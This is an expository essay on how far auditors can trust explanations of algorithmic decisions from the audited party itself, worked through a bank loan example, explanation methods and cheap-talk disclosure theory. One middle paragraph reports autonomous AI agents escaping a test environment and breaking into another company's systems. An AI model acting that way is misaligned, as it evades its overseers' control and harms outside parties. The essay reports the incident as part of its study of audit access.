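# Explanations given by the party under audit: incentives and trustworthiness

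## Who explains, who audits, and what an explanation is

Banks, employers, universities and courts use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a place or bail. Someone who is refused may want to know why, and so may a regulator who suspects a pattern in the refusals. The explanation usually comes from the organisation that made the decision, because it has the model and outsiders do not. This arrangement is convenient when everyone wants the same thing from the explanation, but an auditor may use it to show that the organisation discriminated or broke a rule, and the organisation knows this when it writes the explanation. Computer science, law and philosophy all bear on how much weight such an explanation deserves as evidence. A recurring example in the literature is a bank that uses an algorithm to refuse a loan.

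### The bank, the applicant and the auditor

Mr Smith applies for a loan. The bank runs details such as his income, age and address through a model, which scores him below the cutoff for approval. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call a person in his position the *decision subject*. When he asks for reasons, the bank becomes the *explanation provider*, and when somebody examines its lending, it also becomes the *audited party*. Most of the difficulty arises because the same organisation makes the decision, explains it and undergoes the audit.

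Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, point out that the explanation provider does not always own the model. For example, a small bank might rent its credit model from a vendor and have to explain refusals by a model it cannot inspect.

The *auditor* does the examining on behalf of the public, a regulator or the applicants. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) follows Birhane and colleagues in defining an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) sets out a scale of independence. At the lowest level, the company reviews itself. At the next, a second team that answers to the same managers does the review. Above that, the company pays a separate firm, which is how most third-party audits of algorithms work today.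 At the highest level, somebody else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. For Mr Smith's bank, that auditor could be an examiner from the financial regulator.

### What the bank can hand over

The model is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x$ describing an applicant and returns a decision or a score, $y = f(x)$. Some models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough to read directly. For the rest, the bank can run a separate method after the decision to explain it, which produces what researchers call a *post-hoc explanation*. The common methods are *local*, meaning they explain one decision about one person rather than the model as a whole.

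A toy rule makes the forms easier to compare. Suppose the bank gives one point for every 1,000 euros of annual income, takes off 15 points for applicants from certain postal districts, and lends to applicants with 30 points or more. Mr Smith earns 35,000 euros and lives in one of those districts, so he has 20 points and gets no loan.

A *feature attribution* scores how much each input contributed to the decision. Set Mr Smith beside an applicant who earns 45,000 euros and lives in a district without the deduction: he loses 10 points through his income and 15 through his address, and the attribution consists of those two numbers. Real models rarely split into separate sums like this, so the methods have to approximate. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, give a compact account of LIME, one of the two best-known methods. LIME generates $n$ artificial applicants $z_i$ in the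 neighbourhood of Mr Smith, obtains the model's output for each, gives more weight to those who resemble him, and fits a straight-line formula to the results:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \left( f(z_i) - w^{\top} z_i \right)^2 + \lVert w \rVert_1, \qquad \pi_i = \exp\left( -\lVert x - z_i \rVert^2 / \sigma^2 \right)$$

The explanation consists of the largest coefficients in $\hat{w}$, with the names of their inputs. The penalty $\lVert w \rVert_1$ keeps the list short by pushing minor coefficients to zero, while $\sigma$ sets how near an artificial applicant must be to Mr Smith to count. SHAP, the other well-known method, compares Mr Smith with a reference population. The bank normally chooses $\sigma$, $n$ and the reference population, since both methods need the model's output on a great many invented applicants.

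A *counterfactual explanation* names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In its standard form it looks for the nearest applicant whom the model treats differently:

$$x' = \arg\min_{x' :\, f(x') \neq f(x)} \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Mr Smith might be told, "With 10,000 euros more income, you would have got the loan." Under the toy rule that is correct (45 points less 15 makes 30). It is also correct that he would have got the loan on his present income with an address in another district, which would have given him 35 points. Which change counts as "nearest" depends on how one measures a change in salary against a change of address, which is not a purely mathematical choice. The choice matters because a postal district can stand in for race.

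The bank can also write a prose report about one refusal or about the whole model, without using any particular algorithm. Since the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American law has required a very short report of this kind. A lender that turns somebody down must send a notice with the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and that the official interpretation prescribes no single method for picking the reasons. In the two examples it gives, a lender may name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people at or just above the passing mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Either way, the notice amounts to a feature attribution in words, and the lender chooses the comparison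 group.

Among the longest explanations are the *system cards* that frontier AI companies publish with new models to describe their properties and risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that a company making statements of this kind has inside access but lacks the credibility of someone without a conflict of interest. A long document can also lack detail. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, observe that a high-level summary such as a model card, the older name for much the same document, gives an auditor less information than comprehensive records from training and testing would.

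### What the auditor can reach

An auditor with *explanations only* has the bank's letters and reports, and can check them against nothing but the refusals. Mr Smith is in this position too. He could improve it a little by pooling decisions and explanations with other applicants, an arrangement that Bordt and colleagues mention. The group might then notice two applicants with near-identical finances but different addresses and different results.

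*Query access* lets the auditor submit applications of her own and see the results without seeing the model. In the version that Bordt and colleagues describe, she can invent any applicant and ask for the decision and its explanation, both of which the bank computes in private. She can therefore resubmit Mr Smith's application with only the postal district changed. If the refusal becomes an approval, she has learned from the decisions alone something that the letter about his income left out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least this much access, because the answers are concrete evidence about the particular system under examination.

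With *full access* she gets the model, the source code and the training data. She can rerun the bank's explanation method with other settings, see which inputs the developers considered and dropped, and retrain the model to see how a choice affected it, if she has the staff and computers for it. Authors define the levels of access differently. Casper and colleagues use *white-box access* for the model's inner workings (its weights, its internal activations, the ability to train it further) and *outside-the-box access* for code, data, documentation and the developer's own test results. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data in white-box access. Full access, as used here, includes all of these. Query access is the *black-box* level in both schemes, and *grey-box* access is anything between black-box and white-box, such as when an auditor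 sees the probabilities behind an output but nothing deeper.

Companies resist requests for more access by citing trade secrets and the privacy of the people in their data, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). *AI Forensics* defines its levels by what an investigator can obtain, whatever her official role. In its typical cases, the investigator who sees everything is the model's owner, while the outside regulator has only inputs and outputs and needs the owner's cooperation to get more. The person with the most reason to doubt the bank's explanation is therefore often the least able to check it.

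### Cooperative and adversarial contexts

Bordt and colleagues drew a distinction that the rest of the subject depends on. In a *cooperative context*, everyone who builds, explains or uses the system shares the goal of making it as good and as helpful as possible. Their main examples are debugging, scientific research, and a company that develops software to detect skin cancer and works closely with the doctors who will use it. In an *adversarial context*, the parties' interests conflict, as in university admissions, job applications, bail and Mr Smith's loan. Mr Smith may want to overturn the decision, and the bank wants it to stand.

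A context is adversarial when the parties' interests conflict, even if nobody lies. Good intentions do not guarantee a useful explanation either. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a proof that local post-hoc explanations cannot be useful for arbitrarily complex functions, which applies even to a developer debugging her own model.

Suppose engineers at the same bank notice that the model rejects a surprising number of people who would have repaid, and they take Mr Smith's file as a test case. They run LIME with several settings, SHAP, and a batch of counterfactuals. The results disagree, which is useful to the engineers because each method may point to a different fault. Goethals and colleagues also consider multiple explanations useful to data scientists who debug a model for their own company. One counterfactual changes the decision by changing the postal district,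 so the engineers put it at the top of their bug report. Yadav, Laufer and their co-authors recall that explanation methods began as tools for this sort of work, and that people proposed them as proof of fairness only later.

Some months later, the regulator asks why the bank refused Mr Smith. The same engineers draft the reply with the same tools, and the legal department reads it before it goes out. They write that he would have got the loan with 10,000 euros more income, which is true but leaves out the postal district. A less scrupulous bank could go further and give a harmless reason that played no part in the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* raises this possibility for lenders whose real ground was a protected characteristic. The bank's model and staff are the same as before, but the explanation now goes to a different reader,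 who can do different things with it.

Most real relationships fall somewhere between these two. Bordt and colleagues list medical diagnosis as cooperative only "to a degree". The company with the skin cancer software wants doctors to catch tumours, but it also wants them to keep buying the software. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates three purposes of an explanation: *justification*, which concerns the use of the model as such; *recourse*, which looks forward to what the applicant could do to get a better result; and *contestability*, which looks back at whether the decision should stand. Banks make money from borrowers who repay, so if Mr Smith wants recourse, an accurate answer may suit both him and the bank, though it may not if the bank would rather not have him as a customer. If he wants to contest the refusal, their interests conflict, and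 the sentence about his income gives him little basis for doing so.

A firm can also be in both settings at once. A regulator's examiner and a bank's board both want to know whether the bank's model misjudges credit risk. The examiner also wants to know whether the model puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and the bank has something to lose from that inquiry. Both inquiries draw on the same files and engineers.

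OpenAI was in a comparable position in 2026, after its autonomous AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Like any outside investigator, OpenAI presumably wanted to know how the agents had got out, but it also had obvious reasons to care what the public read about the incident. The terms of the one external investigation fit both motives. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

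Researchers have proposed four ways for an auditor to treat an explanation from the party under audit. Bordt and colleagues would have her disregard it and test the decisions herself. Yadav and colleagues, in *ExpProof*, would have the bank fix its model in advance with a cryptographic record and attach to each explanation a proof that it followed the agreed method. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies language models that report on their own answers, proposes an incentive for honesty. The auditor would choose at least some of her checks without regard to what the report claims, so that an omission gives no protection. The fourth way is to use the explanation as imperfect evidence. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) works out how far explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, though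 its main results assume that the provider tells the truth.

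## Why shared interests produce candour and an audit does not

### The bank's choice

When the regulator asks why the bank refused Mr Smith, the bank can mention the postal district or leave it out. If it mentions the district, it will probably have to compensate earlier applicants and rebuild the model. Call the money it saves by keeping quiet $G$. Let $p$ be the probability that the auditor discovers the omission anyway, and $F$ the penalty if she does. A bank that looks only at its average result will conceal when

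$$G > pF$$

Suppose leaving out the district would save the bank 2 million euros, and the penalty $F$ if this is discovered is 10 million. The bank breaks even when the chance of discovery, $p$, is 0.2. If it puts that chance at 10%, it expects to pay 1 million to save 2 million, so it leaves the district out. At 30%, it expects to pay 3 million, so mentioning the district is cheaper. Audit rules and penalties work by raising $p$ and $F$.

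This assumes that the bank keeps the 2 million even if the auditor catches the omission. If she makes the bank compensate the applicants and rebuild the model, it saves $G$ only when she misses the omission, and the break-even point drops to 2/12, or about 17%. The probability in the formula is also the bank's own estimate, which could be badly off.

The bank's total risk of exposure grows as it repeats the omission. Suppose each refusal letter has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing the postal rule. The bank sends the same kind of letter to everyone it refuses, and if the chances are independent, about 2,200 letters bring the total risk to 20%. But the letters can also lower the chance that each one exposes the rule, because an auditor who has read a convincing account of Mr Smith's income may not think of testing addresses.

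By contrast, if the engineers leave the district out of their bug report, the model goes on refusing people who would have repaid, and the bank loses the interest on those loans. If that comes to 300,000 euros a year, $G$ is minus 300,000, and concealment loses the bank money even with no penalty and no chance of discovery. The bank doesn't have to enforce candour among its engineers, because they have nothing to gain by hiding the fault.

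*Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides by Dean (2017), gives a small model of people with shared interests. A hunt succeeds only if every villager joins, and then each of them gets a benefit of 1. Each villager also has a private cost of hunting, somewhere between 0 and slightly more than 1. If the villagers cannot talk beforehand, nobody hunts, because nobody can count on all the others. If they can first announce "yes" or "no", everyone with a cost of at most 1 says yes, and they hunt if every answer is yes. Nobody gains by lying, even though there is no penalty for it. A villager with a cost above 1 who says yes can only send the others out on a hunt that he does not want to join.

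Treating the bank as a single party is rather coarse for this kind of reasoning. The engineer who put the postal district into the model may fear for her job. She would then have a positive $G$ of her own, and her part of the bug report would need checking too.

### Repeated dealing

People whose interests conflict can still have a reason to be truthful if they expect to meet again. Bordt and colleagues trace people's trust in explanations to long-running dealings between humans. An expert who will need her listener's trust next year has an incentive to explain correctly, because she would lose that trust by giving a false explanation. She may have no such incentive if they deal with each other only once.

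In the inequality, lost trust adds to $F$. Suppose a bank would still save 2 million euros by concealing but faces a fine of only 1 million. If it deals with the supervisor only once, it conceals even if discovery is certain. Now suppose the supervisor returns every year, and a bank she trusts saves 400,000 euros a year through lighter inspections. If being caught would end those savings for ten years, the total penalty is 5 million (ignoring interest), and concealment stops being profitable once the chance of discovery passes 40%.

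An outside firm that audits one model, delivers its certificate and leaves has no such hold over the bank, and neither does Mr Smith, who may never apply there again. Bank supervisors are better placed because they come back, but this gives the bank a reason to be truthful only if they can sometimes tell a true explanation from a false one. Bordt and colleagues treat this as a separate condition. They argue that explanations nobody can sensibly test lose their power to build trust, however long the relationship lasts.

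### What an explanation can convey when nobody can check it

A bank that lies is fined or loses trust only if somebody discovers the truth. An auditor who has only the bank's explanations, and can't test them, might conclude that they are worthless. She would often be right, but economists have identified exceptions in their work on *cheap talk*, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, whether true or false, and that prove nothing.

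Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, a survey of the field, notes that talk can always fail. If the auditor ignores the bank's letters, the bank may as well write the same letter whatever the truth is, and if it does that, she is right to ignore them. Neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, which makes this an *equilibrium*. Game theorists call it *babbling*, and it exists even when the two sides want exactly the same thing, because shared interests make candour worthwhile only if the auditor listens.

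Talk conveys nothing if the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. Sobel's example is a job applicant whose pay depends on how able the employer thinks she is. Every applicant would say whatever brings the highest wage, so the employer cannot tell from their words who is able. Similarly, if every bank wants the auditor to think as well of it as possible, fair and unfair banks will send the same letter.

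The bank's statements are informative only if banks with different faults want different responses from the auditor. Sometimes they do. A bank with a serious fault may want the auditor to find some fault, because one she misses could come out later in court and cost more. But it would like her to think the fault somewhat smaller than it is. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model of this kind of partial conflict in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

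In a common version of it, the bank knows how serious its fault is, as a number $t$ between 0 and 1, and the auditor considers every value equally likely. She reads the bank's report and orders a remedy of size $a$. She wants the remedy to fit the fault, and the bank wants it smaller by an amount $b$, the *bias*:

$$\text{auditor's loss} = (a - t)^2, \qquad \text{bank's loss} = (a - (t - b))^2$$

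When $b = 0$, the bank and the auditor want the same thing, as in debugging, so the bank can report $t$ exactly. With any positive bias, the auditor can no longer rely on exact reports. Suppose $b = 0.1$ and the auditor believes whatever number she reads. A bank with a fault of 0.5 then reports 0.4. If she learns to add 0.1 to every report, the bank reports 0.3, and each further increase in her correction lowers the bank's report by the same amount.

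Rough categories can survive where exact numbers cannot. Let the bank say only "low" or "high", with the boundary at some value $m$. The auditor responds to each word with the middle of its range, so "low" gets a remedy of $m/2$ and "high" gets $(1+m)/2$. A bank exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two words, because otherwise banks on one side of it would switch. Its preferred remedy, $m - 0.1$, therefore lies halfway between the two responses:

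$$m - 0.1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m}{2} + \frac{1+m}{2}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 0.7$$

"Low" covers faults from 0 to 0.7 and leads to a remedy of 0.35, while "high" covers larger faults and leads to a remedy of 0.85. A bank with a fault of 0.8 would prefer a remedy of 0.7, but only those two are available. It truthfully says "high", because 0.85 is closer to 0.7 than 0.35 is. The large gap between the remedies removes its incentive to understate the fault. A bank with a fault of 0.6 wants a remedy of 0.5, which is closer to 0.35, so it says "low". This is also true, because "low" includes 0.6.

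Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, derive the general pattern for an expert who wants more than her listener does, and it applies in mirror image to a bank that wants less. Each category is longer than its neighbour by $4b$. With $N$ categories the shortest has length $1/N - 2b(N-1)$, and since a length must be positive, a report with $N$ categories is possible only if

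$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1$$

The most informative report uses the largest $N$ that satisfies this. The table applies their formulas to several levels of conflict. The last column is the auditor's average squared error after she reads the report.

| Bias $b$ | Categories | Faults that the lowest category covers | Auditor's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exact report | a single value | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 | 0.016 |
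| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.25, the single category covers every possible fault, so the report gives the auditor no information and her error is the same as with no report. Below that bias, an admission is much more informative to her than a denial. With $b = 0.2$, "high" places the fault in the top tenth of the scale, while "low" rules out only that tenth.

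The bank loses from this as well. Its average loss is the auditor's error plus $b^2$, so at a bias of 0.1 it loses about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it reported exactly and the auditor believed it. A bank that did not yet know how serious its fault was would therefore commit to complete honesty if it could. Once it knows, it would rather distort its report, and the auditor expects this, so even a bank that means to be candid has trouble being believed.

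The table shows the most that talk could achieve. Babbling remains possible at every level of conflict, and Jain and Roy have to assume that the parties avoid it. They do give reasons to expect the most informative report, including that both sides prefer it. The model also makes the generous assumption that the auditor knows how large the bias is, and the exact figures depend on the uniform distribution and the squared losses. Crawford and Sobel showed under much more general assumptions that equilibrium reports come in categories, and with some further assumptions that the listener does better as the two sides' preferences grow more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem is correct and they supplied a sound proof.

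Jain and Roy's application shows how far candour can fall while the speaker's knowledge stays the same. A manufacturer must decide how much capacity to build, and headquarters asks a regional manager about local conditions. After good news about demand, she wants a larger expansion than headquarters does. In their main example, if a study reveals demand fully, she can make five distinctions about local conditions when demand is weak and none when it is strong. The study has no bearing on local conditions and only changes how far apart the two sides' preferences are. The bank's engineers are in a similar position when their reader changes from the head of lending to the regulator.

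Sobel's survey also covers ways to learn more from claims that cannot be verified. Chakraborty and Harbaugh found that a speaker with several things to report can sometimes rank them credibly even when she cannot credibly say how large any of them is. So a bank might be believed when it says that it handles postal districts worse than age. But the result needs conditions that an audit may not meet. In the simplest case, the two faults are independent and the listener has no prior reason to think either one worse. An auditor who already suspects the postal districts does have such a reason.

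An auditor could also ask two parties who both know the truth, such as the bank and the vendor that built its model. Honest reports from both can then be an equilibrium if their biases are small relative to the range of possible responses.

### Why silence can look like guilt

The bank can also prove some of what it says, for instance by handing over test results it could not have forged. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory of direct communication into models of cheap talk, in which the speaker can say anything, and models of *verifiable disclosure*, in which she can withhold information but cannot lie. Models of the second kind predict that a speaker who wants the listener to think as well of her as possible will reveal everything, even though she could convey nothing by cheap talk. Grossman and Milgrom each published this surprising prediction in 1981.

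Suppose a test grades lending models from 1 to 5, where 5 is the fairest. Every bank has taken it, and the five grades are equally common. Each bank can show the auditor its certificate or withhold it. If a bank withholds its certificate, the auditor assumes its grade is the average for the banks she believes are withholding theirs.

1. If all the banks kept quiet, she would treat each of them as a 3. Banks with a 4 or a 5 do better than that by showing their certificates.
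2. She can work this out, so she expects only grades 1 to 3 among the silent banks and treats them as a 2. Now the banks with a 3 want to show theirs.
3. That leaves grades 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, and the banks with a 2 come forward.
4. Only banks with a 1 have any reason to stay silent, so she treats silence as a 1.

Economists call this *unravelling*. The steps are stages of reasoning, so nobody has to wait for the others to move. The auditor learns every grade without inspecting any models, and no law has to compel disclosure.

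Half-truths unravel in the same way. In Sobel's version of the model, a speaker may name any set of possibilities that includes the true one. Any bank with a grade from 2 to 5 can therefore say "Our grade is at least 2". An auditor who reasons as above takes this to mean 2, because a bank with a better grade would have said so. The sentence about Mr Smith's income is a half-truth of this kind, because it is consistent both with a model that ignores addresses and with one that penalises them. A sufficiently sceptical auditor would assume that the model penalises them until the bank proved otherwise.

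But she has to know what the bank could have said. Everybody in the example knows that the certificates exist, so they notice when one is missing. A refusal letter that gives four reasons looks complete even if the bank left out a fifth.

### When silence has an excuse

Unravelling starts when the best bank proves how good it is. Sobel illustrates proof with a pianist, who can show that she plays at least as well as she just did, but not that she plays no better, since she may have played badly on purpose. The first kind of proof is enough if she wants to impress. A fair bank has a harder task, because it has to prove that no combination of inputs anywhere in its model stands in for race. If it cannot prove this, it has to stay silent along with the unfair banks, and a bank's silence is no longer grounds for suspicion.

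Proving that its model is fair may also require a bank to reveal a trade secret, and the benefit may not be worth the loss. For example, if fairness is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across banks and disclosure lowers a bank's payoff by 0.1 on the same scale, a bank with a fairness of 0.2 nets 0.1 by disclosing. It also gets 0.1 by staying silent, because that is the average fairness of the banks from 0 to 0.2. The bottom fifth of banks therefore stay silent and the rest disclose. Unless the loss is large, it doesn't justify much silence, but it does give a bank with something to hide a respectable reason not to disclose.

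Sobel points out that full revelation also depends on the two sides agreeing about which news is good. An examiner who cares about credit risk may welcome a model that uses a lot of personal data, while one who cares about discrimination may not. If the bank does not know which examiner will read its file, it does not know which facts to volunteer, and the examiner cannot tell what an omission is meant to hide.

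The failure that matters most for explanations of algorithms was described in earlier work on company managers. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, that would move the share price if released but would not affect the firm's future earnings. Because its release would not affect those earnings, managers could not be withholding it to protect trade secrets. His answer was that investors cannot be sure the manager has any information. A manager who says nothing may be hiding bad news or may have no news, so investors cannot treat silence as proof of the worst.

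The size of the effect is easy to work out for banks. Let fairness again run evenly from 0 to 1, with free disclosure. A share $q$ of banks do not know how fair their models are and cannot prove that they do not know. The others know and can prove it if they choose. Informed banks disclose when their fairness is above some cut-off $x^*$, and the bank exactly at the cut-off is indifferent, so the average fairness of all the silent banks must equal $x^*$:

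$$\frac{q \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-q)\,x^* \cdot \tfrac{x^*}{2}}{q + (1-q)\,x^*} = x^* \quad\Rightarrow\quad x^* = \frac{\sqrt{q}}{1+\sqrt{q}}$$

With $q = 0$ the cut-off is 0 and every bank discloses, as before. But if even a few banks really do not know their fairness, many others can hide theirs by staying silent. If 4% do not know, 17% of the informed banks stay silent, and four out of five silent banks are hiding what they know. If 25% do not know, a third of the informed banks stay silent. Half of the silent banks are then telling the truth when they say they do not know, but the auditor cannot tell which half, so she has to treat every silent bank, even the worst in the country, as if its fairness were 0.33.

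A bank that uses a simple points rule can tell from the rule why it turned somebody down, so $q$ is close to zero and silence is strong evidence of a fault. A bank with a large opaque model can say "we do not know why", and the auditor has to take that seriously because it is often true. A small bank that rents its model from a vendor has an even better excuse. In Dye's terms, an opaque model raises $q$, which protects the banks that do know as well as those that don't. Opacity therefore helps a bank with a fault to hide, apart from any gain in accuracy.

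The calculation takes $q$ as given, but banks have some control over it. A bank that suspects a problem with postal districts can choose not to test for it, and then it really does not know whether the problem exists. An auditor can counter this by asking what tests the bank has run. Mr Smith's bank would be in trouble if the auditor asked that, because its engineers put the postal district at the top of a bug report some months earlier. They did that work candidly, when the bank wanted to find the fault, but it would now be evidence that the bank knew about it.

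### Disclosure in the laboratory

The argument so far assumes that the auditor reasons well and that the bank knows she does. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of how people actually behave in a game where a sender with private information decides whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acts. The researchers also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and receivers what they believed about the information they had not seen.

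Unravelling was incomplete. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Their stated beliefs about the receivers were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs, so it is hard to attribute their silence to confusion about the game. The failure lay with the receivers, many of whom were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback.

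In the example of the graded banks, an auditor with this weakness might treat a silent bank as a 2 when only banks with a 1 are silent. Each of those banks then gains a full grade by withholding its certificate. It does not need Dye's excuse, because the auditor already gives it the benefit of the doubt.

Professional auditors may well be harder to fool than the participants in an experiment, since learning to interpret silence depends on feedback and auditors see many cases. But an auditor gets that feedback only if she eventually learns what the silent party was hiding. A supervisor who returns to the same banks for years will sometimes find out. An auditor who visits once, accepts "we do not know why" and closes the file will probably interpret the next bank's silence just as generously.

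## The case for disregarding the audited party's explanation

Each bank in the certificate example had one true grade, which it could show or withhold. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model has many defensible explanations but no single true one, so a bank with something to hide can pick the one that suits it without writing anything false. They also argue that an auditor with enough access to check the explanation against the model can test the model's decisions herself and doesn't need the explanation, so they advise ignoring it.

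### No single true reason

Bordt and colleagues give two reasons why nobody can expect an explanation algorithm to tell the truth the way a court expects a witness to. One is that the algorithm can cite only the data the model uses. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease from age, blood pressure and similar data, but the real cause is smoking, which nobody recorded. Even if everyone involved is honest, the explanation may name age and can never name smoking.

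The other reason is that, even within that vocabulary, a complex model usually has no unique reason for its output. Suppose the bank's model refused only people who both lived in certain districts and earned less than 45,000 euros. Mr Smith would get the loan if either fact changed. One could divide the responsibility equally between his address and his income, give more of it to whichever is rarer among applicants, or give all of it to whichever he could more easily change. Studying the model would not show the engineers which of these is correct, because the model only determines who gets a loan. A model with hundreds of inputs can contain many such combinations.

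Bordt and colleagues compare the problem to clustering, where an analyst sorts data into groups without a known right answer. She can reject absurd groupings but cannot show that one sensible grouping is more correct than another.

### Four choices that the bank controls

A bank under audit can choose the method used to explain its decisions. Bordt and colleagues trained a model on American census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, and explained its prediction for one person with four methods. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, attributed the largest share to capital gains. An expert might expect the methods to disagree because they measure different things. Bordt and colleagues reply in a footnote that this is their point, since the bank decides what to measure.

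A bank that has settled on one explanation method may still have many explanations to choose from. On the German Credit data, a standard set of loan applicants described by 20 inputs, a common black-box model had more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. Many of them may differ only in detail, so the bank probably has less choice than that, but it needs only one that omits the postal district to avoid disclosing that input.

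The bank also sets the method's parameters, such as LIME's $\sigma$ and the distance measure for counterfactuals. It can add penalties to that measure for changes it considers unrealistic. Bordt and colleagues rely on earlier work here rather than their own experiment, and they concede that researchers have found principled defaults for some parameters, including LIME's $\sigma$. An auditor could also rule out methods whose results do not depend on the model. The bank would still have many methods and settings it could defend.

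The bank's third choice is the model itself. Two models can make nearly the same decisions and still have different explanations, because explanation methods also test the models on unusual or impossible applicants, on whom the two may disagree. On a set of diabetes records, a linear model and a random forest (a large group of decision trees that vote) had test accuracies of 71% and 74% and agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient on whom they agreed. On the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated for a typical person from one model still worked on another model of similar accuracy.

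On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of a model trained on random labels, which makes it difficult to judge an explanation by its appearance. On the same data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single input, while a random forest with similarly low error had none. A bank with a similar choice of models could therefore avoid telling applicants "change this one thing" by using the forest, and defend the choice on grounds of accuracy. It could also deliberately alter the model's behaviour on applicants who could not exist, to produce harmless explanations, but the argument doesn't depend on such manipulation.

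SHAP and some counterfactual methods need a reference dataset. Bordt and colleagues use an artificial example of two population groups to show that changing the reference from one group to the whole population can move almost all of the attribution from one input to another. The same is true of the points rule used to refuse Mr Smith. When a rule adds up points, the SHAP score for each input is the points he received for it minus the average in the reference population. Suppose applicants earn 45,000 euros on average and 10% of them live in the penalised districts, where the average income is 40,000 euros.

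| Reference population | Score for income | Score for address |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −10 | −13.5 |
| Applicants from the penalised districts | −5 | 0 |

Mr Smith lost more through his address than through his income when compared with all applicants, but he lost nothing through his address when compared with his neighbours, because they all lost the same 15 points. Both comparisons are correct, and the bank could say that comparing him with people from similar areas is fairer.

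These experiments are small and use standard public datasets. Most of the evidence on attributions consists of charts for individual people. The supplement shows the first few people in each test set, so finding disagreement did not require a search. The results establish that a bank can choose among explanations, but the experiments did not measure how often a bank with a particular thing to hide could find a respectable explanation that hides it.

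### Why an auditor who can check an explanation can do without it

Suppose the auditor suspects that the letter about Mr Smith's income has nothing to do with the model. To find out, she has to submit applications and compare the decisions with the explanations. Bordt and colleagues point out that with this access she could test for discrimination directly, by putting together her own set of applicants and comparing the approval rates of different groups. The bank has no interest in choosing explanations that reveal discrimination, so she has little reason to look for it in them.

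Checking explanations can take far more data than comparing decisions, which supports disregarding the explanations. To estimate the gap between two groups' approval rates to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs at most about 770 decisions from each group, however many inputs the model has. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats a local explanation as a simple rule together with a region around the applicant in which the rule is supposed to match the model. This description fits LIME but not SHAP. The auditor receives decisions and explanations for people drawn at random from the population, and estimates how often the rules fail in their own regions. If the smallest region contains a share $\lambda$ of the population, the number of people she needs grows roughly as $1/\lambda$.

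That share can be tiny. In an example they constructed, any straight-line explanation of a certain applicant either misdescribes at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion. Applicants who pool their letters, as Mr Smith might, would therefore never have enough neighbours in the region to test the bank's account of it. A few hundred from each group could still compare approval rates, though a gap alone would not prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in income. An auditor who can invent applicants is better off because she can place as many as she likes inside the region.

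All of this assumes that the bank answers the auditor's queries as it would answer real customers, but *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites work on providers who alter outputs to deceive auditors. Bordt and colleagues claim only that the explanations add nothing once the auditor has query access. They leave to further research whether that access is enough to assess everything that matters legally.

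With full access, the auditor can read the code and confirm that the bank ran an honest version of SHAP with sensible settings, but she still cannot say that another reference population would have been the correct one. The authors again recommend that she run her own tests, though they admit that this may be very difficult for a system that a large team has built.

A bank can make its explanations easier for an auditor to check by stating in advance how it picks them. If it promises the nearest counterfactual, she can compute the nearest one and compare. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example where the provider chose by one criterion and disclosed another. The two criteria agreed on every case in the auditor's sample but differed on eight of the first 100 test cases. An auditor with full access can therefore catch a bank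 that breaks its stated rule if she checks enough cases, but she can't tell from that access whether the rule is a good one.

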